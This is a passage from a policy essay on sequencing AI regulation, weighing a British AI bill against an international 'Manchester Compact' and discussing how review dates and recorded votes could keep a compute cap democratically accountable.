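Britain is deciding whether to begin with domestic law or international agreement. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

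There is a decent case for this order. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British law would directly restrain few of them, and companies might launch their models elsewhere first. Agreed principles could also keep countries' rules from clashing.

Agreeing principles before passing the bill looks like the wrong order for making restraint last. Principles alone create no regulator, auditors or legal duty that a court could enforce. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, is part of a ministry, so a later minister could shrink or redirect it without asking Parliament. If the bill waits for a G20 summit in late 2027, it would probably become law in 2028 at the earliest, leaving almost no time to gather supporters before a general election due by August 2029.

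Only four countries had framework climate laws when Parliament passed the Climate Change Act. Now 69 do, and some of those laws are modeled on Britain's. A short AI act could also become a model for other countries while the G20 talks continued. It might put the institute and a duty to report serious incidents into law, and leave the harder limits until other countries agreed. The Conservatives would need to help write it. Cameron's pressure did more to protect the climate act than any clause in it, and there has been no comparable pressure on AI.

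### The case against binding successors

Richard Drax, then a Conservative MP, complained that carbon budgets get tougher and that an incoming government can't change them, which "makes a mockery of our democracy". He overstated the law, because the Climate Change Act lets a government amend a budget after a significant change in circumstances, and Parliament can repeal the whole act. The principle behind his complaint is more serious, and Thomas Jefferson defended it in 1789 when he argued that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after 19 years so that no generation governs the next.

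One democratic argument for restraining AI is that failing to do so also binds later governments, by closing off their options. A government elected in 2036 can lift a compute cap, but it can't take back a superintelligence built in 2031. This doesn't settle the matter, because a later vote can't compensate people who die waiting for a cure that AI would have found.

A binding rule might also be a mistake. Advocates of restraint could be wrong about how dangerous the next models are, or right in 2029 and wrong by 2034. The referendum study should worry them because it suggests that policies often stay in force for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a method that could permanently set how AI systems behave would work just as well for malicious principles as for good ones.

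An agency that decides who may train powerful AI models would have enormous influence over the economy and the armed forces. Its officials might favor companies they hoped to work for, or a president might use it against a critic. Making the agency independent would prevent the president from doing this, but would make favoritism by its officials harder to correct.

Well-designed review dates would solve part of this problem. An expiry date could let the cap lapse by default, as New START did. Patashnik advises short terms only for programs likely to gain a strong constituency, such as dental benefits for older people, and as much permanence as possible for programs whose beneficiaries are scattered, as those of AI restraint are. A better rule would require the regulator to publish its evidence every four years and both houses to then hold a recorded vote, with the cap continuing unless they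 voted to change it. Holding the vote in the year after the midterm elections would keep it out of a new president's first months, when repeal is easiest.

The law should also contain the tests for loosening the cap, so that restraint can end because it has succeeded. Congress could limit the regulator's power by requiring it to publish the reasons for each decision, letting companies appeal to a court, and having a separate body grant exemptions. But each of these safeguards would also give companies another opportunity to weaken the rule.
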